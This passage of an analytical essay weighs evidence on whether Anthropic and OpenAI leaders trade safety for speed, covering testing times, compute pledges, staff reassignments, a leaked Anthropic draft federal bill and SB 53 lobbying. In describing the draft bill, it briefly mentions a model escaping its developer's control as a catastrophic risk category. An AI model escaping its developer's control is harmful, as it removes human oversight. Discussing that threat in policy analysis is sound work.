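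Anthropic had the opposite incentive, because it could have gained ground by saying nothing while OpenAI repaired its systems. Amodei instead published his call for a slowdown in September, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But he did not accompany it with a delay at Anthropic. The only step the company took alone at that stage was to commit to letting outside evaluators in.

### Testing time, staff and computing power

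Delays make headlines because they are rare, and companies more often trade safety for speed when they decide how long to test a model and how many people and chips to give the safety teams. In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

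The reply is a reasonable objection to measuring testing in days. A program that runs 10,000 test conversations overnight may find more faults than five people typing questions for a month. But automated tests look for the problems their designers thought of, and people sometimes need weeks to find others. To judge whether OpenAI had lowered its standards, an outsider would need to know how many serious faults each kind of test found and how many turned up only after release.

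Promises of computing power are easier to check, at least in principle. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it broke up the team responsible, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised share. Altman responded to Leike's public criticism by agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it.

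The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2 percent of the later total. Even so, failing to deliver it is stronger evidence of willingness to trade safety for speed than a shortened test is, because OpenAI chose the amount itself, in public, and better technology does not explain why the team's requests failed. The remaining innocent explanation is a company-wide chip shortage, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whose work to cut.

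There is little data from 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other safety projects. That is about 2 percent of the 5,567 Anthropic employees Andrew Trask counted on LinkedIn in July, but a larger share of the technical staff. Such engineers are scarce, so taking them off the teams that build the next product is a real sacrifice.

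The size of the sacrifice depends on what the reassigned staff would otherwise have done. Pretraining specialists have less to do while a pretraining run is on hold, so lending them to other teams until January would sacrifice little. Lending inference engineers would sacrifice more, because they would have been busy. A useful disclosure would give the number of people and the share of computing power devoted to safety every quarter. The definition of what counts as safety would have to stay fixed, because otherwise a company could increase its reported safety staff by renaming a team.

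### Calls for a slowdown and the text of bills

Executives can ask for regulation in public while their lobbyists weaken it in private, so the text of a bill can be better evidence than an essay about it. Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. In September Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.

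On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

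Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, but Anthropic's version would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To block a model, the US Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft would not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

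The draft also barred the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move too slowly, since someone who believes this should want an agency that can act without Congress.

Hashim concludes that business interests won out over safety. His own account suggests that Anthropic also wanted protection from arbitrary orders because the government had already singled it out. Mowshowitz, whom he quotes, thinks Anthropic feared rules enforced against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. A company could want such protection without wanting to go faster, but the same clauses would also protect a company that wanted to go faster.

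Anthropic first defended the draft, and a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. He said it left out newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, because the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the criticism, Cimino conceded that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

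Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a much stronger position, writing in his November essay that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He may always have believed this and overlooked what his lobbyists were circulating, the backlash may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted to repair the company's reputation. The wording of Anthropic's next draft would help show whether its lobbying has also changed.

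### SB 53 and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the strongest evidence in its favor. The law, which California passed in 2025, requires frontier companies to publish safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in it when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically perilous, and that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote to California's governor in August 2025, while the bill was pending, asking the state to treat companies as already compliant if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had testing agreements with the federal government.

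OpenAI's request would have spared companies from following several sets of rules, which is a legitimate aim, but it would also have let them avoid any duty that existed only in California. The Information's report that AI companies had lobbied against whistleblower laws also suggests that companies wanted to avoid such duties, although Amodei's account suggests that the report does not describe Anthropic's final position on SB 53. But Anthropic's federal draft would have overridden SB 53 a year after the company helped to pass it. That could also have removed the state law's protections for whistleblowers, unless the federal text replaced them.

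Critics can attribute a company's support for a bill to self-interest as easily as its opposition. A company that already publishes safety plans can comply with a disclosure law more cheaply than a smaller competitor, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of regulatory capture. But if either position is taken as proof of self-interest, no position could count in a company's favour, and lobbying would be useless as evidence.

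Companies reply that someone can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a bad bill. An executive who supports mandatory testing could indeed reasonably reject a law that let one official ban any model without giving a reason. The reply is more convincing when the company names a bill it would accept and asks for amendments that leave its own obligations at least as strict. It does not help Anthropic much with the October draft, because Anthropic wrote that draft itself. The company could say that it offered what it thought Congress might pass. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft need not contain everything its sponsor wants, but in a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he calls this one "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have displaced.

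The later post also describes a dispute between Calvin and Amodei over Anthropic's whole record. Calvin listed nine examples of conduct that fitted poorly with the company's calls for caution, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the draft bill. Amodei answered with a list of costly acts from the previous year, including SB 53, strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. He called four of Calvin's examples ordinary business from before the call for a slowdown, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled three others better.

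Each man chose the examples for his own list, so comparing the lists' lengths is not informative. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, which the public could not see, left Anthropic no choice. If a company had no choice about an act, the expense is not evidence of how much it values safety.

### Reluctant and eager racers

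Even with perfect information about costs, an observer could not tell an executive who races reluctantly from an eager one, as in the two-company game. In a hypothetical example from RogerDearnaley, Anthropic's leaders think AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if they build it first and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. If they stopped alone and a rival took their place, the chance would fall by 20 points, so they would keep going even if they thought a joint slowdown would raise it to 90 percent and wanted one more than anything else.

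An executive who wanted only money and fame would keep going too. The reluctant executive's argument also depends on his belief that his own company is the most careful. If the leaders of three companies each believed this about their own company, at least two would be wrong, though Paulhus' work on self-deception suggests that all three could be sincere.

Bayes' rule shows how little ordinary racing reveals. Suppose an observer initially thinks an executive is equally likely to be reluctant or eager. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

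| What the executive does | Chance if reluctant | Chance if eager | Observer's new estimate that the executive is reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delays alone | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Delays while the main rival is also held up | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| Delays alone, at high cost | 10% | 1% | 91% |

If an executive never delays alone, the estimate barely changes, because most reluctant executives don't either. A costly delay while no rival was held up would be powerful evidence, but few executives of either kind would choose one. Anthropic's six-week wait belongs somewhere between the second and third rows, because OpenAI had recently been held up too, but no accident forced Anthropic to wait.

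Support for rules that would bind one's own company can also distinguish the two kinds of executive, if the rules are hard to abandon. Calvin's list included the third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its safety rulebook, which dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop alone if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but outsiders cannot observe that belief or enforce the promise.

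Some of Amodei's legislative proposals would put tighter limits on Anthropic. He wants the government to be able to stop companies from training dangerous models or using them internally, as well as from selling them. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect them in court. A company eager to race would normally want that protection, so lobbying for a bill without it would be evidence of willingness to give up speed for safety. Writing an essay in favor of such a bill is weaker evidence, because the company gives up little if Congress never acts.

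Even support for a binding law is ambiguous evidence when the law would favour its supporter. A company that is two months ahead might welcome a rule that makes everyone wait 90 days, because it could still be two months ahead afterwards. Support is stronger evidence when the rule would hurt the supporter more than its rivals. According to Calvin, Claude now leads 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. A long ban on using new models for such work would hurt Anthropic more than a competitor whose engineers rely less on AI, so Amodei's support for such a ban is harder to explain as self-interest.
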